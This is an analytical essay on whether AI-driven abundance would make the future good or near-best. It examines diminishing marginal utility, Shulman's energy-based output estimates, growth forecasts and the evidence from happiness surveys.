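# Abundance after AI as a reason to expect a good future

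## What the argument from abundance claims

The argument from abundance is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will make nearly everything cheap, so the future will go well by default. On this view, nobody has to plan an ideal society, because ordinary people with plenty to spend and the freedom to spend it as they like will produce a good one.

*Transformative AI* means AI that can do nearly all the work people do, and so changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Abundance* means a state in which goods and services are cheap and each person has many times more of them than today. The argument links the two through the cost of labour. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that labour drives the cost of most goods and services, and that its price will fall towards zero once capable AI joins the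 workforce. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he added a feedback loop in which people build the first million humanoid robots by conventional means, and those robots then refine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. If that happens, he argued, growth will speed up sharply.

### Utility, wants and diminishing returns

Economists use the word *utility* for the benefit a person gets from what they have. A want, here, is anything a person would take for themselves if it were cheap enough, such as a warm house, a cure for a bad back, or a month by the sea. Hopes about how strangers live or what the world will be like in a thousand years are not wants in this sense, and the argument from abundance mostly leaves them aside.

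A family of four living on $30,000 a year could use another $10,000 to clear the overdue rent, replace the boiler and pay for the dentist. The next $10,000 might buy a more reliable car. If the family had $300,000 a year, an extra $10,000 would buy a somewhat better hotel on holiday, or go into savings with no noticeable effect. This happens because the family buys the most pressing things first, so each later purchase meets a less urgent want. Economists call this *diminishing marginal utility*, meaning that each further unit of wealth benefits its owner less than the one before.

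If that is right, a small share of a very large output could provide for everyone. Suppose output per person rose to a hundred times today's level. One per cent of it, shared equally, would give everyone an income equal to today's average, and ten per cent would give them ten times that.

Wealth can matter less as it grows, however, without ceasing to matter. Benefits that shrink at every step can still add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually passes any number. They can also approach a ceiling, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds 2. Diminishing marginal utility is compatible with both patterns. The claim that plenty would leave people with almost nothing further to gain requires something like the second pattern, or a very slow version of the first, and only evidence about how people value money can settle which one holds.

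Satisfied wants are also not quite the same as a good life. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well: pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. The disagreement makes little practical difference at today's incomes, because money, health and schooling help on every account. It might matter a great deal in a civilisation that could redesign its own members, since one way to satisfy everybody would be to breed or engineer people who want very little.

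### The premises

Laid out step by step, the argument has two strands. The first concerns what people would get:

1. Transformative AI arrives, people keep control of it, and it produces abundance.
2. The benefit a person draws from extra wealth falls quickly, so that beyond some level more wealth makes little difference to them.
3. A small part of total output could therefore give almost everyone nearly everything they want for themselves.
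4. Almost everyone does receive that much, whether through ownership, taxes, wages or gifts.

If all four hold, the result is *universal satisfaction*: a state in which nearly everyone alive gets nearly everything they want for themselves.

The second strand concerns what people would be like:

5. As societies grow richer, their members become more tolerant and humane.
6. The same will happen when the riches come from AI.
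7. People in an abundant world will therefore mostly treat others decently, including those who have no power to insist on it.

Optimists often state premise 3 and then proceed as though they had established premise 4. But premise 3 concerns what a small part of output *could* do, while premise 4 concerns what the owners of that output *will* do. The world already produces enough food for a great many people who do not get it. The argument therefore needs a further reason to expect owners to share. The second strand may supply one, since tolerant and humane owners would presumably share. If premise 5 or 6 fails, premise 4 needs other support, such as law or widespread ownership.

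Rudolf and Florence make both halves of the case in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. They expect AI and a basic income paid to everyone to cover food, water, shelter and clothing, which would free people for friendship, craft and art. They also hold that economic growth is closely linked to tolerance and liberalism, because when there is more to go round, people gain less by fighting over shares, and those who are good at it lose standing. The mechanism political scientists have tested most is different. It involves *postmaterialist values*, the priority that people raised in security give to self-expression and quality of life. Rudolf and Florence also list what could prevent a good outcome, including politics, conflict and the fierce status contests that break out among people who lack for nothing.

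### A good future and a near-best one

People draw two conclusions from these premises, often without distinguishing them. One is that the future would be good compared with today. The other, more ambitious conclusion is that it would be close to the best humanity could attain.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the ambitious conclusion precise in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, two of which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. They define a *best feasible future* as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *near-best* future has at least 90 per cent of the value of a best feasible one, and a *mostly-great* future has at least 50 per cent.

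Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. To place any other future on the scale, they compare a guarantee of it with a gamble that yields a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The future's value is the *p* at which the two are equally good. So anyone who calls a world of universal satisfaction near-best is committed to saying that a guarantee of it is at least as good as a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

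Plenty of people would say exactly that, and without much hesitation. Moorhouse and MacAskill feel the pull themselves. They reject the ambitious conclusion, and they grant that their own position is not intuitively obvious, since it means hoping for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction in preference to a guarantee of many futures that would be truly wonderful. (Hoping is not the same as choosing. One can think the gamble better and still think it wrong to run such a risk on other people's behalf.)

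Evidence for the modest conclusion gives very little support to the ambitious one. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the world as it is 1, and a world of universal satisfaction 50. The modest conclusion is then true by a wide margin. If the best feasible future is worth 55, universal satisfaction achieves 91 per cent of that value, and the ambitious conclusion is also true. If the best feasible future is worth 5,000, universal satisfaction achieves only 1 per cent of it, and the ambitious conclusion is false. People would be just as much better off than they are now in both cases, so a comparison with the present cannot show how close a future comes to the best feasible one.

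Optimists usually offer this kind of comparative evidence. Rudolf and Florence report that across 142 countries, life satisfaction has a correlation of 0.79 with income per person on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of income counts as an equal step. This strong correlation supports the view that being richer tends to be better for people, though it cannot by itself show that higher income causes the higher satisfaction. The data contain no information about the best possible lives or societies, because no country in the study has them.

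Even the modest conclusion depends on whether animals' lives count. Farms and slaughterhouses now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year under factory conditions. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and spread as the world grew richer. MacAskill thinks the animals' suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. If animals' lives have some weight, factory farming is an example of cruelty growing along with wealth, which also bears on premise 7.

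Which of the two conclusions we accept affects what we should work on. MacAskill gives an example in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the century and, if it survives, reaches a future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then add 2 per cent of the best feasible value (20 points of probability times 10 per cent). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent (80 per cent times the missing 90), or 36 times as much. If the ambitious conclusion is right and the default future is worth 90 per cent, removing the risk adds 18 per cent and making the future as good as possible adds only 8. Someone who believes that abundance delivers a near-best world therefore has good reason to work on survival rather than on improving the future.

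### Who makes the case

The leaders of the large AI companies often state the first strand, and their claims have grown bolder. In September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, predicted that humanoid robots would bring an "age of abundance" in which money might not even matter (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*). At the White House on 29 September he said the most likely result was a universal high income rather than a basic one. He added that robots and superintelligence, or SI (AI far more capable than people), would give everyone in the world better medical care than he gets. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called out (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). Musk replied that jobs have always changed, which did not answer the reporter's challenge to premise 4.

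Altman's version is more conditional. In 2021 he wrote that AI would create enough wealth to meet everyone's needs if society managed it responsibly, but that most people would end up worse off if policy did not adapt. By 2025 he expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, which with good governance could in theory let people have anything else. The same essay is in some tension with premise 2, because Altman also expects people to find new things to want and their expectations to rise as fast as capabilities. If he is right, abundance could make people much richer without ever giving them nearly everything they want.

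Altman told the United Nations in September 2026 that AI could resemble a new Renaissance or a new Industrial Revolution "of upheaval and disarray". Christopher Koopman (2026), who heads the Abundance Institute and expects AI to do a great deal of good, replied in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance* that Altman had his history backwards. He points out that an English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475, despite the art of the period, and that industry later cut English child deaths before the age of five from one in three to about one in 200. He says industry also brought ordinary people power, democracy and individual rights. His argument is a historical version of the second strand. It is also a warning about premise 4, because Koopman thinks the regulation Altman favours would give the gains to incumbents and officials.

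Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, comes closest to stating the argument philosophically. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that everyone can share the coming abundance, and that people should decide for themselves what the best life is because there is no single objective answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the name *easygoing liberalism* for the moral outlook that turns this into the ambitious conclusion. On this view, what matters is that people get to live the lives they want, so material abundance and individual freedom are basically enough for a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against the view, and their test case is a *common-sense utopia*, a free, happy and peaceful society of a hundred billion people.

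Most of the company leaders claim only that the future can be far better than the present, so it would be unfair to attribute the ambitious conclusion to them. They also have products to sell. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, acknowledged this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei 2024), where he gave the fear of sounding like a propagandist as one reason for saying little about AI's benefits. The researcher Carl Shulman has no such product to sell, and his estimates of the resources each person might command give premise 1 some support from physics.

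### The assumption of human control

All of this depends on people staying in charge of the AI. Amodei calls the risks the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. In his 2025 plan, Altman proposes first solving the alignment problem, which means making sure AI systems reliably pursue what people want over the long term, and then spreading access widely. Rudolf and Florence attach the same condition.

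People making the optimistic case take seriously the condition that humans keep control of AI. At the United Nations in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that humans could lose control of AI systems (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Altman went further on a podcast released on 6 December. He said governments would need to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and that his confidence that nothing would go wrong if AI were left to improve itself without limits was "not super-high" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). The argument from abundance therefore shows at most that the future would probably go well if people keep control, and a reader has to multiply that probability by their own estimate of the chance that people do.

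Human control can also mean control by very few humans, which would satisfy premise 1 and could still defeat premise 4.

The first question is how much wealth there could be per person, since nothing else matters if the answer is "not much more than now". The next questions are how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which wants, such as the want for rank, no quantity of goods can meet, and who would own the wealth. The second strand covers whether richer societies do become more tolerant, whether that link would survive the end of paid work, and whether people with more than they need would spend the surplus on others. The last questions are how much of the best feasible future a world of satisfied people would capture, which moral views would call that nearly everything, and whether people with different ideals could divide up the resources in a way that closes the gap.

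## Estimating how much there could be per person

Carl Shulman uses the energy available to run machines to estimate how much there could be per person. He explains the estimate in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of work people do.) He assumes that AI and robots can do every job and use energy as efficiently as human brains and bodies. Machines would then build more machines, so workers and factories would no longer be scarce, and natural resources such as energy would limit production.

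### The energy budget

About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the Earth's atmosphere. Humanity uses around 10¹³ watts, or about 1,250 watts per person. Shulman supposes that machines capture 5 to 10 per cent of the sunlight, or 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ watts. For 8 billion people, that is 1.25 to 2.5 million watts each, which he rounds down to a million. Each person would then have about 800 times as much energy as today.

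A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. A million watts per person could therefore power 50,000 AI workers as efficient as the brain, or 10,000 human-sized robots as efficient as the body. Splitting the power evenly would give each person 25,000 AI workers and 5,000 robots. Physics allows thinking to be this efficient, since brains achieve it, but engineers may not. If computers needed 100 times as much power as a brain and all the power went to AI workers, each person would have 500 of them.

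Even at 50 per cent efficiency and with no sunlight lost to the atmosphere, generating a million watts per person would require covering about 8 per cent of the planet with solar panels, an area larger than a quarter of its land. Shulman points out that most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica. He thinks rich people might prefer to leave the oceans empty, and suggests moving energy-intensive computing into space.

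Nuclear reactors could replace the panels, but waste heat would limit their use, and Shulman thinks this is the hardest limit to escape on Earth. The energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the planet warms until it radiates away as much as it takes in. He estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth. If people eventually used about half of that, each person would have 50 trillion AI workers instead of 50,000.

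All these figures depend on who counts as a person. Ordinary reproduction can raise the human population by at most about 4 per cent a year, so machines would multiply much faster at first, though people could catch up over thousands of years. Digital minds, which run on computers and may have interests of their own, are a more immediate difficulty. Shulman thinks many AIs will probably have desires and welfare. If each of the 50,000 AI workers had an equal claim on the proceeds, the power budget would be about 20 watts each.

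### What the labour would be worth

Shulman values this labour at $100 an hour, a wage millions of Americans already exceed. An AI worker doesn't sleep, retire or take holidays, so it works all 8,760 hours of the year and does $876,000 worth of work. Fifty thousand AI workers for every person on Earth do about $44 billion worth of work per person each year, which he rounds up to $50 billion. World output today is roughly $14,000 per person, so $44 billion is about three million times as much.

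People would be far less than three million times better off, because today's prices reflect today's scarcity. Lawyers charge a lot because there are few of them and many people want their time. Each extra expert would do less urgent work than the last, and someone with 50,000 of them would have very little for the ten-thousandth to do. Shulman himself says that if energy becomes a hundred or a thousand times more plentiful and skilled thinking millions of times more plentiful, an hour of a lawyer's time must become tens of thousands of times cheaper relative to a piece of toast. Similarly, machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic as the clerks who once did sums for a living, but the extra sums are worth far less than a billion times those clerks' wages.

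The figure is much lower if we price the workers at what they cost to run. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 20-watt worker costs a fifth of a cent an hour. The same 50,000 workers are then worth $876,000 a year in total, or about 60 times today's output per person. The market price would probably be between a fifth of a cent and $100. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* explains that the price stays high if AI workers find profitable new things to do faster than factories can make more chips and robots, and falls if the factories are faster. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that land and energy are likely to become the main constraints in the long run, because investment cannot create more of them. Further workers would then add little.

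So the $44 billion is what it would cost to hire that much labour now, and it greatly overstates the benefit. Even the low figure is a very large increase, but it doesn't account for how quickly extra wealth stops mattering to the person who has it.

### The economists' objection

Many economists doubt that output would grow anywhere near this much, because having plenty of one thing helps little while something else that is needed stays scarce. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Economists call the scarce parts *weak links*. The classic example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a seal failed.

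Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a formula. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, while output from the other tasks stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of

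(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by less than a fifth, and in 95 per cent of the economy it multiplies output by only about 3.6. For output to rise a hundredfold, machines would have to take over all but about one part in 46,000 of the economy.

That last result is too pessimistic, because the formula leaves displaced workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining 5 per cent of tasks, each of those tasks could have up to 20 times as many workers, and output could in the best case reach about 70 times its starting level. But transformative AI does only *nearly* all the work people do, and output still depends enormously on how much is left.

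Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If every kind of machine improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The infinite result is a sign that the model omits physical limits. If some essential tasks do always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a per cent a year. Tasks they think may need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class.

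These simulations rest on some rough inputs. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". More importantly, no machine in the history they draw on could do everything, so that history is weak evidence about what would happen if one existed. When they assume full automation, their model produces explosive growth.

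### Shulman's replies

Shulman's replies predate this paper but address the same argument. He says computers have had modest effects because they could do only a small portion of the economy's tasks. Historically, doubling the amount of computing raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. Doubling the number of people in a place tends to double its output or more once buildings and equipment catch up, because people can do all the jobs. An AI that could also do all of them should raise output as extra people would.

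He thinks many objections rest on the unstated assumption that AI will fail at some job. When someone says that brilliant research will still need managers and marketers, he answers that an AI that can learn any human occupation can learn management and marketing. People could do manual work under the AI's direction until there were enough robots. He thinks the main thing holding robots back now is the lack of good control software.

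Shulman also accepts that one sector that is hard to improve could come to dominate spending, much as other sectors did when farming became cheap and shrank to a small part of the economy. But people became far richer as that happened. He imagines that AI cannot improve something that makes up 1 per cent of the economy, while everything else grows a thousandfold. He argues that by the time this item takes up nearly all spending, people must be at least a hundred times better off. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain close to his figure, around 90-fold, if σ is 0.5, but only about sevenfold if σ is 0.3. So the disagreement depends heavily on how well plentiful things can stand in for scarce ones, and nobody has measured that for an economy in which almost everything is plentiful.

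On speed, he notes that a leading AI chip of the time cost about $30,000 and did roughly as many calculations per second as a brain. A chip doing work worth $100 an hour would pay for itself in 300 hours. Solar panels in good desert sites already take only about eight months to generate the energy used to make them, and he expects improvements to cut that to around a month. Chip factories take years to build, but he attributes much of the delay to companies' fear of overbuilding and the time it takes to train staff.

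Shulman finds it harder to dismiss processes that can't be hurried, such as pregnancy and some experiments. He grants that such a process could slow everything down, but says he has found no good candidate for one that would stop fast growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies shortages of human judgement, of data, and of computing power for training and experiments that might slow AI research itself. Governments could slow growth too. Shulman expects that places that allow rapid construction would pull ahead and that others would follow, though he thinks the great powers might agree to go somewhat slower for safety.

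### Current forecasts

Most forecasters expect much less growth than Shulman does. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records of accurate prediction) between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to be growing at about 2.5 per cent a year in 2030. Respondents also forecast growth in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance. The median forecasts of annual growth in the late 2040s under this scenario were 3.5 per cent from economists, 4.0 from superforecasters and 5.3 from AI specialists.

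Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI literally bananas*, attributes the modest growth forecasts in several of the economists' papers, including Jones and Tonetti's, solely to a belief that powerful AI is far off. Karger and colleagues, however, found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about when it would arrive. Their survey's scenario describes AI that beats people at *most* tasks. If weak links matter, AI that does all tasks could have very different effects, so the survey doesn't directly test Shulman's claim.

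*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the years to 2030, and in the most modest of its three scenarios AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by then. Other estimates are much higher. RAND, an American research organisation, found that by 2045 an economy where AI can replace people entirely would be three times larger than one where it only assists them. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts growth of 30 per cent or more by 2040 because they expect automation to come sooner than Jones does. Shulman thinks the world economy could eventually double in well under a year.

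The table shows how long total output would take to grow tenfold and a hundredfold at each growth rate, if the rate held steady. Output per person would take a little longer if the population grew.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years to 10 times | Years to 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Karger and colleagues, median forecast for 2030 | 93 | 186 |
| 3.5% | Economists in the same survey, rapid AI progress | 67 | 134 |
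| 5.3% | AI specialists in the same survey, rapid AI progress | 45 | 89 |
| 10% | Jones and Tonetti, fast simulation, around 2040 | 24 | 48 |
| 30% | Bayesian Investor, expectation for 2040 | 9 | 18 |
| 100% | A doubling every year, slower than Shulman thinks possible | 3 | 7 |

### How much plenty the argument needs

The argument from abundance can work with a tiny fraction of $44 billion each. In the earlier example of a hundredfold rise, sharing 10 per cent of output equally gives each person $140,000 a year, and a family of four $560,000. At ten times today's output, the same 10 per cent gives each person only $14,000, which is today's world average and leaves many wants unmet. Tenfold growth could be enough only if people divided nearly all the output equally.

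A hundredfold rise is therefore a reasonable target if owners share a little, and Shulman thinks it would be enough if governments kept redistributing at today's rates. It would bring output to $1.4 million per person, about one thirty-thousandth of his headline figure. If each dollar of output took as much energy as it does now, this would need about 125,000 watts per person, or half a per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. That is an eighth of Shulman's energy budget, and it doesn't require anything from space.

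Physical limits therefore leave plenty of room for the first premise, and incomplete automation is the greater threat to it. If a twentieth of the economy still needed people and displaced workers could not move into it, output would rise less than fourfold, and even an equal split would give each person only about $50,000 a year. Slow growth would delay abundance rather than prevent it. At the 3.5 per cent annual growth that economists expect under rapid AI progress, the hundredfold rise would arrive around 2160, too late for almost everyone now alive.

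## Measuring how fast extra wealth stops mattering

If output rose a hundredfold and owners shared a tenth of it equally, each person would have about $140,000 a year. How much people would still gain from the other nine-tenths depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth falls as they get richer. Economists measure that speed with a single number, the *curvature*, written γ (gamma).

### The formula

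The standard formula for the benefit, or utility, that a person gets from a living standard *c* is

u(c) = (c^(1 − γ) − 1) / (1 − γ).

When γ is 1, *u* is the natural logarithm, ln *c*. If today's living standard is set to 1, today's utility is 0 for any γ, so *u* measures how much better off someone is than now.

An extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) times as much to someone at living standard *c* as to someone at living standard 1. If γ is 1, a person ten times as rich gets a tenth as much from an extra dollar, and if γ is 2, they get a hundredth as much. If γ is 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody.

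Benefit has a ceiling only when γ is above 1. If a person's living standard keeps rising tenfold, each rise adds 2.3 units of utility at γ = 1, so the total eventually passes any number. At γ = 2 the rises add 0.9, then 0.09, then 0.009, and the total never reaches 1. In general, each tenfold rise adds 10^(1 − γ) times as much as the one before it. When γ is above 1, that factor is less than 1 and utility can never exceed 1/(γ − 1). When γ is below 1, every tenfold rise adds more than the last.

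### What a very small share would be worth

Suppose total wealth came to a million times today's living standard per person, roughly the scale of Shulman's headline estimate. Suppose also that each person received only 0.01 per cent of that, a living standard 100 times today's.

At γ = 1, the share yields ln 100 = 4.6 units of benefit, a third of the 13.8 that the whole million would yield. At γ = 1.26, it yields 2.68 units out of 3.74, or 72 per cent. At γ = 2, it yields 99 per cent of the attainable benefit.

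| γ | Value of an extra dollar after a tenfold rise | Ceiling on utility | Benefit from 0.01% of the wealth | Share of the wealth needed for 90% of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | none | 33% | 25% |
| 1.26 | 1/18 | 3.85 | 72% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 1/32 | 2 | 90% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1/100 | 1 | 99% | 0.001% |

In the more modest case of a hundredfold rise with a tenth shared out, people would get 50 per cent of the attainable benefit at γ = 1, 65 per cent at 1.26 and 91 per cent at 2.

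Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have suggested that in a world with very many digital minds, 0.01 per cent of resources might be 90 per cent as good for humans as all of them. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on their paper, objects that they never explain how they reached these figures. In the example above, the claim is true if γ is about 1.5.

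### Estimating curvature from surveys

One way to estimate γ is to observe how people handle risk, since someone who gains little from extra money has little reason to gamble for it. These estimates range from near 0 for game show contestants to above 10 for people buying insurance.

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, distrusted these figures, partly because people are poor at predicting what will make them happy. They instead used six surveys that asked people how happy or how satisfied with life they were. The surveys covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005 and included about 212,000 answers from people aged 30 to 55. The researchers put the answers on a 0 to 10 scale, adjusted for age, sex, education, marriage and employment, and looked for the γ that best fitted the link between happiness and household income.

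The best fit was 1.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. Analysed separately, the six surveys gave values between 1.19 and 1.34, which is impressive agreement for such different questionnaires. Results were also similar for men and women, and for the more and less educated. Doubling an average income went with a modest gain of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points out of 10.

People who are happy for other reasons might also earn more, which would bias comparisons of rich and poor. Layard and colleagues could check this in Germany and Britain, where surveys followed the same people from year to year. When they looked only at changes within each person's life, the link between income and happiness was about a third weaker but had much the same shape. People might also squeeze their answers together near the top of the scale, but correcting for that lowered γ only slightly, to 1.24.

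Small differences in γ matter a great deal at great wealth and hardly at all at ordinary incomes, which is a problem for the argument from abundance. With a typical slope from these surveys, the predicted happiness of someone on twice the usual income differs by only about 0.04 points out of 10 between γ = 1 and γ = 1.26, which is very hard to detect. At a hundred times the usual income, the predictions differ by more than one point. Even if 1.26 is the right central estimate, the confidence interval alone is consistent with the 0.01 per cent share delivering anything from 59 to 82 per cent of the attainable benefit.

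### Whether happiness levels off

The popular claim that money stops buying happiness at $75,000 a year is based on *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010). Kahneman and Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily telephone poll of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Respondents answered yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether they had felt happy, worried or sad for much of it. They also rated their life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

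Daily mood improved with income up to about $75,000, close to the average American household income at the time, and then stopped improving. Ratings on the ladder kept rising with income. People with incomes above $120,000 rated themselves 0.23 points higher than those on $90,000 to $120,000, who rated themselves 0.23 points higher than the next group down.

The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth suspected that the yes-or-no questions had hidden the gains. People who already answer yes to "were you happy?" can't give a higher answer if they become happier. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". He collected 1.7 million answers. Average mood rose in a straight line with the logarithm of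 income, and the slope was practically the same above $80,000 (0.110) as below it (0.109). The straight line corresponds to γ = 1, so this result favours the case in which benefit has no ceiling.

His volunteers were not a representative sample, though their incomes were close to the national pattern. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites studies that, unlike his, found no link between income and daily happiness in either the American Time Use Survey or a long-running German household survey.

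Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three found the levelling off only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people. In that group, each doubling of income went with a rise in happiness of about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale for incomes below $100,000 a year, but only about 0.2 points above that. They suggest that money does little for the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement or clinical depression. Among the happiest 30 per cent, happiness rose faster with income above $100,000 than below it.

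Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, disputes even that much levelling off. Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the older study instead of estimating it, and fitted a separate line on each side of it, without requiring the two to meet. When Arslan estimated the shape from the data, a straight line fit about as well. He found too few people above $200,000 to tell what happens there.

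The evidence from mood shows no firm sign of a ceiling within the range of ordinary incomes, but the gains are small. Median happiness was about five points out of 100 higher at $250,000 than at $15,000. If that trend continued, an income a thousand times higher than today's would add about 12 points. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of having a headache.

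### The very rich

Ordinary surveys contain few rich people, so Killingsworth compared his sample of American workers with two wealthy groups from older studies, one of millionaires around the world and one from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that the wealthy averaged between 5.5 and 6 out of 7 for life satisfaction, against about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000 and just above 4 for people on low incomes. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, the gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners.

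The picture is less clear among millionaires alone. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, analysed two surveys of about 2,000 millionaires each, in 17 countries. In one survey, people worth $1.5 million and people worth more than $15 million were almost equally happy, and the averages for all the wealth bands fell between 5.79 and 5.97 out of 7. Only people worth more than $8 million in that survey, and more than $10 million in the other, were happier than the least wealthy millionaires. Those who had earned their money were slightly happier than those who had inherited it.

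Satisfaction seems to jump between a good salary and a first million or two, and then to rise very little. A single smooth curve does not fit this pattern well. One possible explanation is that the groups are not comparable. The typical millionaire in Donnelly and colleagues' surveys was a middle-aged man with an income of $100,000 to $150,000, no more than many of the workers Killingsworth surveyed. Savings may also give people a security that a salary does not. There is also little evidence about the very richest people. The only sample from the Forbes list that Donnelly and colleagues knew of was from 1983 and had 49 people.

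### Growth, adaptation and lottery wins

All these studies compare richer people with poorer people at the same time. Abundance would make everyone richer together, which may benefit them less. In the 1970s the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that Americans had become much richer over the decades without reporting any clear rise in happiness, which is now called the *Easterlin paradox*. One explanation is that people judge their income by what others have, so raising everyone's income doesn't make them happier. If this were the full explanation, γ would be irrelevant, because making everyone richer would bring no lasting gain.

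Most researchers now think the paradox is at least overstated. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013) finds that well-being keeps rising with the logarithm of income, both between countries and between people within a country, with no sign of satiation. The newest large study, *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026), follows countries over time, using interviews with 177,948 people in 33 European countries between 2006 and 2023. Countries with twice the income per person scored about 0.9 points higher on life satisfaction, out of 10, and 0.6 points higher on emotional well-being. Income growth within a country over time went with gains of nearly the same size per doubling.

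These are associations, and they do not hold everywhere. In Denmark, Norway and Britain, among the richest countries in the study, well-being barely moved with income or moved in the opposite direction. Within countries, the gains also shrank as income rose, and for emotional well-being they shrank faster than a logarithm would predict. Fors Connolly and colleagues also cite work by Easterlin and O'Connor on ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018, which found that long-run changes in happiness followed welfare state generosity and had no significant link with economic growth.

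Another reason for doubt is that people get used to what they have, so the pleasure of a pay rise fades. Kahneman and Deaton argue that the difference in well-being between two people whose incomes differ by $100,000 is far smaller than the joy and misery they would feel if they swapped places. Killingsworth told Nautilus, in *Does More Money Make Us Happier*, that he finds the idea that people always return to a fixed level of happiness "a little bit overblown".

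Lotteries are a good test because they hand out money at random. In 1978, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman found that 22 winners of about $480,000 on average were no happier than their neighbours, but a sample that small could easily have missed a moderate effect. Gardner and Oswald later followed 137 people who had won up to about $200,000. The winners had more mental stress in the year of the win and slightly better well-being two years later.

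Much better evidence comes from Sweden, where Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed a large sample of lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared big winners with matched players (*Long-run effects of lottery wealth on psychological well-being*, 2020). The winners were more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later, with no sign of the gain wearing off. The effects on happiness and mental health were clearly smaller. Much of the gain in satisfaction seems to have come from winners feeling better about their finances, which fits the ladder results in the American poll.

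Adaptation therefore does not cancel the benefit of money, at least for how people judge their lives. But a lottery winner becomes richer than the neighbours, so we can't learn from these studies what happens when the neighbours get richer too.

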